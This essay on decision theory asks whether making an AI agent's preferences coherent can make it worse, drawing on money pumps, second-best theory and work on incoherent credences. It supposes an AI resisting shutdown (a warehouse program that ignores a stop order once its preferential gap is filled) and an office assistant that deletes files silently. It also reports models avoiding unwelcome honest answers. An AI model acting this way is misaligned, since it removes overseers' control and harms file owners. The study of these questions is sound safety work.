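# When making an artificial agent's preferences coherent makes the agent worse

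## What coherence means for an agent and what counts as repairing it

Decision theory is the study of the reasoning behind choices. It deals with agents, which are anything that can weigh options and pick one, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Much of it concerns how an agent's preferences ought to fit together, whatever the agent wants. The usual answer is a short list of rules, called axioms, and an agent whose preferences obey all of them is coherent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea breaks one of these rules. Perhaps more surprisingly, so does someone who cannot rank a career in law against a career in music.

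Engineers can retrain an artificial agent to remove circular preferences. A change of this sort is a coherence repair. It often improves the agent, but it can also make the agent behave worse even though its preferences obey more of the axioms. For example, the agent may begin to resist when its overseers try to switch it off, or pursue a mistaken goal more steadily.

### The four axioms

The standard list is based on work that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It covers preferences over lotteries, which are options with a known chance of each possible outcome. A sure thing is a lottery with only one possible outcome. A ≽ B means the agent likes A at least as much as B. If A ≽ B holds but B ≽ A does not, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them.

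Completeness is the requirement that the agent can compare any two options. For all A and B,

A ≽ B or B ≽ A.

Requiring an agent to be able to rank its options looks doubtful in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), where the options are two more people learning to read and two more people reaching the age of sixty. The requirement seems more reasonable when the options are investment portfolios.

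Transitivity is the requirement that comparisons carry along a chain:

if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

The drinker of tea, coffee and cocoa breaks this rule because their preferences form a cycle. An agent whose preferences are complete and transitive can rank any finite set of options from best to worst and number them, though the numbers show only the order.

Independence concerns chance. If an agent prefers A to B, then mixing the same third option into both should not reverse the preference. For any probability p strictly between 0 and 1,

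if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C.

A traveller who prefers a week in Cardiff to a week in Bangkok should also prefer a coin toss between Cardiff and home over one between Bangkok and home.

Continuity is the requirement that no outcome be so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed. If A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

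pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C.

Under the continuity axiom, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C still prefers A to B when A carries a small enough risk of C, and still prefers B to C when C comes with a small enough chance of A. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a study of language models, describes the axiom as ruling out lexicographic preferences, in which one consideration always comes first and the rest only break ties. It is also the hardest of the four axioms to catch an agent breaking. The economist Isaiah Andrews points out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that conditions of this kind impose no restrictions when the collection of options is finite.

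Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem ties the four together. An agent's preferences satisfy all of them if and only if there is a function u, which gives every outcome a number, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ),

where the p's are the chances of the outcomes o₁ to oₙ. Such an agent is an expected-utility maximiser. The numbers come out of the agent's own attitude to risk. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok has to be 3/4. Set them at 1 and 5 instead and Bangkok comes out at 4, which describes the same preferences on a different scale.

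The theorem concerns only how an observer can describe a set of preferences. A maximiser need not have any such numbers in its head or its code, and it can satisfy the axioms whether it prefers Cardiff or Amsterdam, kindness or cruelty. Andrews writes that a model that satisfies every axiom in a closely related set acts on some well-defined beliefs and some well-defined utility function, but that "both could be terrible".

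### Gaps and indifference

An agent can have incomplete preferences even if it must choose whenever it faces two options. Always taking the same option suggests that it prefers that one. If its choice varies, it may be indifferent between the two, or it may have no ranking of them, in which case its preferences are incomplete.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, posting online as EJT, separates them with a sweetening test, which means making one option slightly better and seeing whether a preference appears. Someone offered two pots, each holding ten one-dollar bills, does not care which they get. If one pot gains an eleventh bill, they prefer that pot. They were indifferent before, and any improvement, however small, breaks indifference.

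A later paper, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), gives a contrasting example. A customer has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still has none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though the customer likes them. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that persists when one option is slightly improved. Other changes can create a preference. Thornley, for example, would choose the pistachio if the shop added raisins to the mint.

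No utility function can represent the customer's preferences. A utility function assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The customer has no preference between pistachio and mint, so their utilities would have to be equal, and the same goes for pistachio and mint with chips. Mint and mint with chips would then have the same utility. But the customer prefers mint with chips, so its utility must be higher. This contradiction comes from representing the preferences with numbers, not from anything strange in the preferences themselves.

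The difference between a gap and indifference can show in an agent's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a view, popular among economists, on which preferring something just is being disposed to choose it, so completeness holds automatically if the agent must always choose. Thornley also defines preference by behaviour, but on his definition an agent prefers X to Y if it would choose X every time, and lacks a preference if its choice between them would vary at random. The customer then shows a gap by picking at random between pistachio and mint, and at random between pistachio and mint with chips, but always taking mint with chips over plain mint.

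Most philosophers instead treat preference as a judgement that explains choices, and many see nothing irrational in having formed no judgement. Most decision theorists, following the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, do ask that preferences be coherently extendible, which means that it should be possible to fill the gaps without breaking the other rules. This condition ensures that a repair can fill the gaps consistently, but it doesn't determine how. The ice cream customer could coherently come to rank pistachio above both kinds of mint, below both, or between them.

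### Money pumps

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms uses the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept or had for free.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with a professor negotiating a job in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B, because the extra prestige is worth a little money, and B to C for the same reason. But C pays a lot more than A, so the professor prefers C to A. The professor holds A. The corrupt dean offers C in exchange for A and $20, and the professor accepts. The dean then offers B for C and another $20, and finally A for B and another $20. The professor is back with the original contract, $60 poorer, and the dean is about to offer C again.

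A professor who knows the whole sequence in advance can work backwards from the last trade, see where the second one leads, and stop after the first with contract C. Gustafsson accepts this and changes the order of the offers so that reasoning backwards leads the professor to lose money. The dean first asks for $20 to end the meeting at once, with contract A unchanged. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer B for A at no charge, and if the professor refuses that as well, C for A at no charge. The professor would accept the last offer, so the offer before it is really a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. The first offer is therefore really a choice between B and contract A less $20. The professor has already shown a willingness to pay $20 to get from B to A, and so pays. Refusing every offer would have left the professor with A and the $20.

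The money pump for a preferential gap is weaker because it relies on trades that the agent has no preference for making. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to either one does not make the agent prefer it. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album in exchange for both, and the agent may well agree, since it has no preference. The trader then offers the egg alone in exchange for the album, and the agent may agree again for the same reason. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with only the egg when it could have kept the egg and the dollar.

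The word "may" matters because the owner of the egg could have declined either trade without acting against any preference, and would then have lost nothing, whereas the professor's preferences compelled each payment. Gustafsson calls this kind of pump non-forcing. It is a poor scheme for the trader too, who might end up with the egg and no album. Gustafsson also builds a longer pump that does force the agent. It depends, among other things, on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it passed up earlier. An agent can escape the longer pump by rejecting that principle and following a rule about its own past refusals.

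### The dispute over coherence theorems

People who discuss advanced AI have often used money pumps to argue that very capable agents will look like expected-utility maximisers. They reason that incoherent agents throw away things they value, and that very capable agents would not.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is the most readable statement of the case. In its first example, someone whose preferences among onion, pineapple and mushroom pizza form a cycle pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts two free swaps and ends up with the mushroom slice again, a penny poorer. The essay then considers a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible from a fixed budget. Either the administrator's spending fits a single price per life, or the same money could be reallocated to save more people.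 (Options too large for the remaining budget complicate this slightly.) The administrator may find it repugnant to put a price on a life, and may never think of one, but an outside observer could still work out the price from the accounts.

Yudkowsky illustrates independence with an adapted version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin toss decides whether one gets to play at all. In the example, a switch selects the gamble and starts at the $1 million. Before the toss, a person with these preferences pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin comes up in their favour, they now prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move the switch back, so they have spent two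 cents and the switch is where it started.

The essay's larger claim is that many separate arguments of this kind converge. Each rules out one sort of self-defeating behaviour, and what remains is a piece of the same structure of probabilities and utilities. Yudkowsky thinks no rival theory of choice has nearly as much support. He adds in a footnote that the essay's demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, rather than theorems themselves, and in the text he cites Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as an actual theorem of this kind.

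In a 2023 post, Thornley disputes a claim that people draw from this literature, that theorems show an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser. A strategy is dominated if the agent itself ranks its result below that of another strategy it could have followed. Thornley examines the theorems that writers cite and finds that none of them shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects axioms to a utility function and does not involve dominated strategies. Wald's theorem does involve them, but it assumes completeness and transitivity, so it does not apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

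Dutch book arguments concern an agent's beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the agent's own stated odds that guarantees the agent a loss. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give a real example in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked a language model for the chance that a stock's next daily return would fall in a certain range just below zero, in a matching range just above zero, and in the two ranges combined. The model answered 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167. The first two add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor who backs each narrow range and bets against the combined one, in equal amounts, makes about 1.1 cents per dollar staked whatever the stock does. The model's probabilities are incoherent, but making them coherent would not constrain its preferences, so the Dutch book cannot show that an agent's preferences must be complete.

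Some readers thought Thornley's title overstated. One commenter used "coherence theorem" for any proof that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property, which clearly includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The commenter also noted that a very powerful AI could violate an axiom only in some trivial situation that never arises, which would hardly affect the case for worrying about it. Thornley accepted the looser usage but maintained that no one has proved even the weak claim that every agent which is not a maximiser will pursue a dominated strategy in at least some situation.

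Thornley is right on that narrow point, and Yudkowsky partly concedes it in a footnote. But a money-pump argument can be good without being a theorem, so each one has to be judged separately. The pump for cyclic preferences works even against an agent that foresees it, and Gustafsson lists Decision-Tree Separability among its assumptions but not completeness. His arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, and the one for continuity is only close to a money pump. Much therefore depends on the case for completeness. The simple pump for it is non-forcing, and the forcing one requires a principle that a designer could leave out of an agent.

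Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences obey the axioms. That conclusion doesn't depend on whether the agent will ever meet someone who would exploit its preferences, and Gustafsson says the argument against cycles is not meant to show that cycles are likely to have bad effects. But those likely effects are most of what matters to someone deciding whether to alter a working system.

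### Who makes a repair, and three ways it can leave an agent worse

A coherence repair is a change to an agent's preferences, decision rule or training meant to make the agent satisfy an axiom or consistency norm it had violated. For example, getting the ice cream customer to rank pistachio above mint with chips would change the customer's preferences, and teaching the professor never to buy back a contract already given up would change the professor's decision rule.

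A designer can make the repair directly, by writing a complete ranking into the agent, or a training process can make it. Andrews proposes giving a language model large numbers of artificial choice problems, computing how far its answers depart from the axioms, and penalising the departure during training. For probabilities, the penalty is the profit that the best Dutch book would make. Nobody has to supply correct answers, because the model's own responses reveal the inconsistency. Andrews presents this as an addition to other training signals, since it leaves open which beliefs and goals the model ends up with. The agent might also repair itself. If it understood money pumps, it could fill the gaps in its preferences as a precaution. Thornley discusses this worry and tries to answer it.

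Some changes make an agent's preferences more coherent without anyone intending it. The preference data that developers use to align AI systems generally come from people who had to pick one of two options every time and could not call them incomparable, a practice that *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that the stated preferences of language models become more transitive and more complete as the models get larger. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and found that cycles become rarer and preferences stronger as capability rises. These changes are not repairs, strictly speaking, because nobody set out to enforce an axiom, but they are still evidence about what more coherent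 agents are like.

Whether a repair has made an agent worse depends on who is judging. Three standards are worth keeping apart.

One standard is the agent's own earlier preferences. By this standard, a repair does harm if it leads the agent to a result it would previously have ranked below another available result. Money-pump arguments rely only on this standard. In the professor's case, the repair helps because a professor whose preferences are no longer cyclic keeps the $60.

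Another is the aims of the agent's designers, and coherence does little to guarantee that an agent serves them. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent but useless. Wang and colleagues found that all 20 of their models had a strong preference for avoiding questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. A model that always avoided such questions would violate no axiom, but it would serve a developer who wanted honest help worse than a model that sometimes answered them.

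The last is safety to others, meaning whether the repaired agent is more likely to harm people or escape their control. An agent can serve its designers' aims and still be unsafe, because the designers may be careless or want something harmful.

A repair can be acceptable by the agent's own preferences and still make the agent less safe. Suppose a program that runs a warehouse overnight has a preferential gap between two outcomes: being stopped by staff at midnight with half the orders packed, and running until morning with all of them packed. It prefers neither, and a few more or fewer parcels in either outcome would not change that. Thornley's POST proposal (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) would deliberately build in such gaps, so that an agent has no stake in when its overseers shut it down. Now suppose an engineer fills the gap, and the program comes to prefer running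 until morning. By its earlier preferences, nothing has gone wrong. It used to rank neither outcome above the other, so in a straight choice between them it cannot end up with the one it once liked less. But it now has a reason to ignore the staff's stop order at midnight.

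## Why meeting one more requirement can leave an agent worse off

The engineer who filled the warehouse program's preferential gap made its preferences more coherent but also made the program harder to stop. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general account of how this sort of thing happens, the theory of the second best. It covers cases where the best outcome requires several conditions to hold together. If one of those conditions can't be met, breaking some of the others as well can give a better result than meeting them all.

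### The theorem in a bowl of fruit

Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, explains the theorem with a small example. Someone has *a* apples, *b* bananas and *c* cherries, in any fractions they like. Their welfare is

F = ab + bc + ca,

so each fruit is worth more to them when they have more of the others. They cannot have unlimited fruit, and the amounts have to satisfy

a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1.

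The best they can do is about 0.577 apples with 0.668 each of bananas and cherries, which gives a welfare of about 1.218.

At that point no small swap of one fruit for another would help, which means that two conditions hold. First, the extra welfare from slightly more apple, divided by the extra welfare from slightly more cherry, equals the ratio in which the two fruits use up the limit. Second, the same holds for bananas and cherries, which in this example means that their quantities are equal.

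Now suppose something forces the apple–cherry ratio to be twice what it should be, much as a tax that doubled the relative price of apples would. The person ends up with too few apples and can no longer reach a welfare of 1.218. Since they cannot meet the first condition, they do better by also breaking the second, which is to keep bananas and cherries equal. If they keep them equal, they have about 0.30 apples and 0.79 of each of the others, for a welfare of about 1.097. If they instead have 0.328 apples, 0.626 bananas and 0.946 cherries, their welfare is about 1.108.

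The loss from keeping the second condition is only about 1% here. The theorem shows that such losses can occur, but calculating their size requires the exact functions, which people rarely know outside textbook examples.

According to Daoust, the theorem applies only if a problem has a quantity to maximise, a limit on the ways of maximising it, and at least three variables that can change by degrees. Most importantly, the variables must interact, so that the best value of one depends on the others. A car and petrol interact because neither gets anyone to work without the other. Two cars interact because the second matters little until the first breaks down. Drinking and driving interact because each may be pleasant alone but they are dangerous together. Where variables do not interact, correcting them one at a time is safe. Anyone repairing an agent's coherence therefore needs to know whether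 the fault they plan to remove interacts with one that will remain.

### Four ways of getting closer to an ideal

Daoust points out that "getting closer" to perfect coherence has at least four meanings, and they can conflict. It is therefore less obvious than it sounds that an agent which cannot be perfectly coherent should get as close as it can.

One way to be closer to the ideal is to have a total value closer to the best possible total. Getting closer in this sense is an improvement by definition, so it gives no guidance about what to change. Another is to bring the variables themselves closer to their ideal settings. This can mislead when value dips between the agent's present position and the ideal, because an agent that can only get partway will end up in the dip. A third is to preserve as many as possible of the relationships that hold in the ideal case, such as the equal amounts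 of bananas and cherries. The theorem is about this third sense, which Daoust thinks is the most plausible of those that turn out to be wrong.

Daoust thinks the remaining meaning, sharing as many features as possible with the ideal, is plainly unreliable. If the ideal party has 100 guests and cake for 100, but nobody comes to the actual party, baking all that cake matches one feature of the ideal and wastes the cake.

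Coherence repair usually relies on this last meaning. The ideal agent satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, and a repair makes a real agent satisfy one more of these axioms. The theorem does not directly apply to such a change, because it needs variables that change by degrees, and an agent either satisfies an axiom or doesn't. Daoust faces the same problem with the rules of probability and avoids it by measuring how far an agent is from satisfying them. But a single example is enough to show, without the theorem, that adding one feature of an ideal can do harm.

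Daoust gives an everyday example in *Imperfection, Accuracy, and Structural Rationality*. A good grandchild visits Grandma on Sunday and phones beforehand to say so. A lazy grandchild who knows they won't visit should not phone to say they will. The grandchild ought to both phone and visit, but it doesn't follow that they ought to do either one without the other.

### A machine with two faults

The same pattern can arise between an agent's goal and its ability to pursue it. Suppose a nature reserve runs a weeding machine that is supposed to dig up knotweed, an invasive plant. Its goal is mistaken, because it gives equal priority to digging up a rare orchid. It also has poor follow-through. Before it starts on a patch, it prefers finishing the patch to moving on, but halfway through this preference reverses, although nothing about the patch has changed. Each week it starts ten patches and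 finishes two, and the plants grow back in the other eight.

Six in ten patches contain knotweed and the other four contain orchids. Clearing a knotweed patch is worth 1 to the reserve, and losing an orchid patch is worth −3, so the average finished patch is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. A machine with the correct goal would start only on knotweed patches, so every patch it finished would be worth 1.

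| Value to the reserve per week | Finishes 2 patches in 10 | Finishes all 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken goal | −1.2 | −6 |
| Correct goal | +2 | +10 |

An engineer notices that the machine keeps reversing its preferences and fixes only that fault. The machine now clears ten patches a week instead of two and no longer abandons work it has started, so the repair is a success by the machine's own preferences. But the reserve's weekly loss grows from 1.2 to 6, which makes the machine five times as bad by the aims of the people who run the reserve.

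Whether better follow-through helps depends on how mistaken the goal is. The agent finishes more patches, which helps if the average finished patch has positive value and hurts if it has negative value. With these costs, the average is positive if more than three quarters of the patches contain knotweed. If nine in ten did, the same repair would raise the weekly value from 1.2 to 6. Correcting the goal before the follow-through therefore improves results at each step, while the reverse order makes them worse before they get better.

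Poor follow-through is still not a good safeguard. It spares the knotweed as well as the orchids, and it would fail if the machine happened to finish the wrong two patches. Anyone who knew the goal was mistaken would correct it. The example matters when nobody knows, or when the goal is harder to correct than the follow-through.

### Keeping bad information in quarantine

The weeding machine's second fault happens to limit the damage. The philosopher Andy Egan argues that fragmented belief, a kind of incoherence, can be useful for the same reason, and that an agent may be more rational for having it. A fragmented believer uses some beliefs in some situations and different ones in others, rather than applying all their beliefs to everything they do.

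*Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan 2021) borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that the railway at Princeton ran roughly north–south, that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true, but Lewis could get by because he used them on different occasions. On the train, he would have pointed along the tracks to show which way was north, while on Nassau Street he would have pointed across the road.

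Suppose Lewis's belief about the railway is false. While he keeps this belief separate from his belief about Nassau Street, he gets north wrong only on the train. Now he notices the conflict and merges everything into a single consistent map. If he keeps the belief about the railway and gives up the one about Nassau Street, his beliefs will be consistent, but he will get north wrong on the street as well as on the train, along with anything he works out from it, such as which side of the street gets the afternoon sun.

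Egan argues that an agent which cannot help forming some beliefs unreliably may do well to quarantine them, because this stops the errors from spreading through inference and limits how much of the agent's behaviour they can misdirect. Egan compares two agents who have strong evidence for the same claim. One consistently disbelieves it, while the other believes it for some purposes and suspends judgement for others. The second agent is less unified but plainly closer to what the evidence supports.

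Fragmentation also has costs. In one of Egan's examples, a storm cuts the power to a house, the television goes off, and the person watching it goes upstairs to check email on a desktop computer. The person knew that the computer needed electricity but did not use that knowledge when it was needed. Egan thinks it better, other things being equal, for a well-supported belief to guide more of what an agent does. Merging can also go well. If Lewis had compared the evidence for each belief and dropped the weakest, he would have had a map that was both consistent and correct. So the case for fragmentation holds only where the agent has a source of error that it cannot fix and cannot reliably identify when beliefs conflict.

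### When moving toward coherence is guaranteed to help

There is a strong reply to this, at least for beliefs. The philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel studied agents whose credences, or degrees of belief from 0 to 1, break the rules of probability. They found that some ways of moving toward coherence always help, even if the agent stops partway.

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.4 that it will not, so the two add up to 1.2 when they should add up to 1. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, counts a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and adds up the squared differences between those values and the credences. Moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.7 and 0.3, reduces the forecaster's inaccuracy from 0.20 to 0.18 if it rains and from 1.00 to 0.98 if it stays dry. Going only halfway, to 0.75 and 0.35, also reduces inaccuracy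 in both cases, by 0.015.

The same movement also protects the forecaster from a Dutch book. At the original credences, a bookmaker could sell them a $1 bet on rain for 80 cents and a $1 bet against rain for 40 cents. Exactly one bet would pay out, so the forecaster would be certain to lose 20 cents. At the halfway point the certain loss is 10 cents, and at the nearest coherent pair it is zero. De Bona and Staffel proved that there is always a way to approach coherence that brings both benefits. The accuracy result holds for a range of plausible measures, as David Thorstad notes in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* (2024), a paper otherwise critical of coherence as a goal.

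With the Brier score, the accuracy result has a simple geometric explanation. Perfectly accurate credences are always coherent. They are 1 for rain and 0 for no rain if it rains, and the reverse if it doesn't. When an incoherent agent moves straight toward the nearest coherent credences, it gets closer to every coherent set of credences, including the perfectly accurate one.

Daoust describes an agent, Anna, who cannot take this route. In a weather version of the example, Anna knows that the chance of rain is 60%, but a mental quirk keeps her credence in rain at 0.8 or above. She can freely choose her credence in no rain. If she follows her evidence and sets it at 0.4, her expected inaccuracy is 0.52. If she sets it at 0.2 to make it coherent with her credence of 0.8 in rain, her expected inaccuracy rises to 0.56. Moving to the nearest coherent pair would reduce her expected inaccuracy to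 0.50, but she would have to lower her credence in rain to 0.7, which she cannot do.

Daoust's example is compatible with De Bona and Staffel's theorem, which guarantees an improvement when a repair can adjust every credence involved. Anna's repair keeps the faulty credence and changes a sound one to match it. Much of the danger in coherence repair arises this way, and a designer can often predict it by asking which of the agent's attitudes the repair can change.

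### Luck and the ranking of incoherent agents

De Bona and Staffel also want to compare agents by their distance from coherence. On their view, an incoherent agent is to that extent more rational than another if it is nearer to coherence. Babic objects in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* that a single coin toss can reverse such a ranking.

Babic's two agents, A and B, have opinions about how biased a coin is. A's credence is spread over the possible values of θ, the coin's chance of landing tails, according to 1/(1 − θ), and B's according to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). Coherent credences would add up to 1 over all the possible values. B's add up to π, or about 3.14, and A's add up to infinity, so B is nearer to coherence. They toss the coin once and both apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences in light of evidence, without rescaling the result. If the coin lands tails, A's total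 is still infinite and B's is π/2, so B is still nearer to coherence. If it lands heads, B's total is also π/2 but A's is exactly 1, so A is now perfectly coherent and B is not.

Neither agent did anything wrong, and neither controlled the coin. Babic thinks that a verdict about who is more rational should not change because of how the coin landed. One could reply that incoherent agents should rescale their credences whenever they update, but this would remove the incoherence that De Bona and Staffel set out to measure. One could also reply that incoherent agents should update by some other rule, as De Bona and Staffel do in *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021). They point out that the standard rule is not defined for incoherent starting credences, and they use a betting argument to work out what makes a good updating plan, whether or not the agent starts out coherent.

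Babic's objection is therefore weaker than it first looks, because it depends on how incoherent agents ought to learn, which is unsettled. It also leaves much of the case for approximate coherence intact. Babic finds the betting argument compelling, and the example is consistent with the finding that an agent becomes more accurate by moving toward the nearest coherent credences. The objection does apply to anyone who ranks agents by how incoherent they are and assumes the less incoherent one is better, because new evidence can reverse the ranking even if both agents respond to it in the same way.

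### The price of a coherent method

De Bona and Staffel compare finished states of belief, but to make its beliefs or choices more coherent, an agent has to change the methods that produce them. Thorstad argues that, beyond a certain point, methods that produce more coherence tend to produce less accurate judgements and worse decisions.

The main example compares two car buyers. A simple buyer looks only at price, and checks safety only if two prices are equal. This buyer's choices never form a cycle, but the buyer will take the cheapest car however dangerous it is. A more sensible buyer also compares price first, but ignores price differences under $1,000 and safety differences of up to one star. Suppose car A costs $19,000 and has four stars, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. The sensible buyer chooses A over B and B over C, because the prices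 in each pair are close and the first car is safer. But the buyer chooses C over A, because C is $1,200 cheaper. These preferences form a cycle. The sensible buyer could remove it by adopting the simple buyer's rule, but would then choose the one-star car over either of the others.

In a second example, a shopper thinks carefully once, chooses a muesli, and buys it by habit until something prompts them to think again. Meanwhile, the boxes shrink and the price goes up. When the shopper reconsiders, they switch to granola. Their preference has reversed even though neither cereal has changed since the previous week, when they chose the muesli. A shopper who applied one crude rule every week, such as always buying the better-tasting cereal, would never reverse like this, but would keep buying an overpriced muesli.

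Thorstad identifies two general causes of incoherence in these cases. Agents with limited time do better with a variety of methods, and different methods can give different answers to the same question. They also do better with methods that take in more information when a decision is close, so they judge the same option on different grounds at different times. In a companion essay, *Accuracy and Coherence*, Thorstad uses these causes to explain why humans, the most cognitively sophisticated animals, also seem to be the least coherent.

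The argument rests on examples rather than measurements, and Thorstad says only that the trade-off is common. The car example also leaves out a buyer who puts a price on each star of safety and compares the totals. That buyer would be coherent and would not automatically end up with the one-star car. Thorstad answers that considering everything is often too much work for an agent with limited resources. This is convincing for a person comparing dozens of features in a showroom but less so for a program comparing two numbers, although a program with a harder task may face the same limits. More broadly, an engineer who retrains an agent changes the process behind its choices, so a theorem about the finished credences cannot show that the retraining will help.

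### From beliefs to preferences

Much of this reasoning about beliefs also applies to preferences, because second-best reasoning requires only that an agent's faults interact and that there is some standard for judging the result. Thorstad's argument covers decisions as well as judgements, but Egan writes about belief and sets fragmented desires aside as "a different can of worms".

De Bona and Staffel's results carry over less well. More accurate credences usually lead to better decisions. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* defends Staffel's view that the practical value of credences lies in guiding an agent to actions that produce as much utility as possible. It amends her approach by arguing that the size of an agent's certain loss to a bookmaker is a poor measure of this value, and that the right measures of accuracy do better. But an agent acts on its own utilities,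 so the weeding machine would dig up more orchids if it had more accurate beliefs about where they grew.

Making preferences coherent also does not guarantee that they improve. Suppose a designer values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, and has an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by a strength of 1. If we treat these strengths like a forecaster's credences and replace them with the nearest coherent set, the agent becomes indifferent among all three options, with every strength at zero. Its squared distance from the designer's preferences falls from 9 to 6. But the old agent chose correctly in two of the three pairings, while the new one picks at random and is right in 1.5 on average.

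The geometry behind the accuracy theorem also requires a coherent target. Beliefs meet this condition because their target, the truth, is always coherent, but the preferences a designer wants an agent to have may not be. If the designer wants the warehouse program to have a preferential gap about being stopped at midnight, every complete set of preferences differs from the target. Filling the gap in a program that already has it therefore moves the program away from what the designer wants.

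## Breaking a preference cycle by an arbitrary choice

A designer may want an agent to have a preferential gap, but it is hard to think of a reason to want a preference cycle. The money pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* costs a cyclic agent money even if the agent foresees it, so anyone who finds a cycle will usually want to remove it. Transitivity rules out the cycle but doesn't determine which preference to change, and the people around the agent may care more about that choice than about the cycle.

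### Three repairs of one cycle

Suppose an office has an AI assistant that clears old files out of shared folders. Before deleting a file, it can ask the owner. It can also delete the file and record this in a log, or delete it silently. The assistant prefers asking to logging, because the owner can stop a mistake before it happens. It prefers logging to silence, because a record helps the owner to recover the file. But it prefers silence to asking, because questions interrupt people. Writing A for asking, L for logging and S for silence, its preferences are

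A ≻ L, L ≻ S and S ≻ A.

Each preference has a sensible reason, but the preferences form a cycle because the assistant prioritizes different considerations in different comparisons. For example, logging doesn't interrupt anyone either, but the assistant overlooks this when it compares logging with asking.

Reversing any one of the three preferences removes the cycle.

| Preference reversed | New ranking | What the assistant does when all three options are open |
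|---|---|---|
| Silence over asking | A ≻ L ≻ S | Asks first |
| Asking over logging | L ≻ S ≻ A | Deletes and logs |
| Logging over silence | S ≻ A ≻ L | Deletes silently |

All three rankings are complete and transitive, and utilities of 2, 1 and 0 represent each of them. A training penalty for breaking the axioms, like the one Andrews proposes, would be zero for all three. But people in the office would find them very different. If silence ranks first, the assistant destroys files without telling anyone. It also stops keeping a log when the owner is away and it cannot ask, although it used to keep one every time.

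Keeping the cycle isn't safe either. Suppose the assistant compares two options and then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with asking and logging, asking wins and then loses to silence. If it starts with logging and silence, it ends up asking, and if it starts with silence and asking, it ends up logging. The option it considers last always wins, so the order of the options can determine whether anyone is told about a deletion.

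Changing as little as possible is a neutral rule for choosing a repair, but it can leave several repairs tied. The pseudonymous blogger niplav, in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, draws preferences as arrows between options and looks for the ranking that requires the fewest added or deleted arrows. For the assistant, three of the six possible rankings require twice as many changes as the three in the table, which tie. Such ties are common, and in niplav's computer trials, the average number of equally close rankings rose as the number of options grew.

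The strength of the preferences can determine how to break the cycle. Suppose that over many trials the assistant picks asking over logging 90% of the time, silence over asking 70% of the time, and logging over silence 60% of the time. Reversing the weakest preference puts silence on top. Ranking the options by their average win rate puts asking on top, with 60% against 55% for silence and 35% for logging. Both methods are reasonable, but neither uses information about what the office wants. A reader of niplav's post suggested penalizing some changes more than others, to reflect people's preferences about their own preferences. That could produce the right ranking here, but only because someone had already decided which preferences were worth protecting.

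The designer could also declare all three options equal. This satisfies completeness and transitivity, but it discards every preference the assistant had. (Turning just one preference into a tie isn't enough. If the assistant is indifferent between silence and asking but still prefers asking to logging, transitivity requires it to prefer silence to logging, but it prefers logging to silence.) An assistant that is indifferent among all three might pick at random and delete silently a third of the time. Any small improvement also breaks indifference, so an assistant that places any value on time will always delete silently if doing so saves a fraction of a second.

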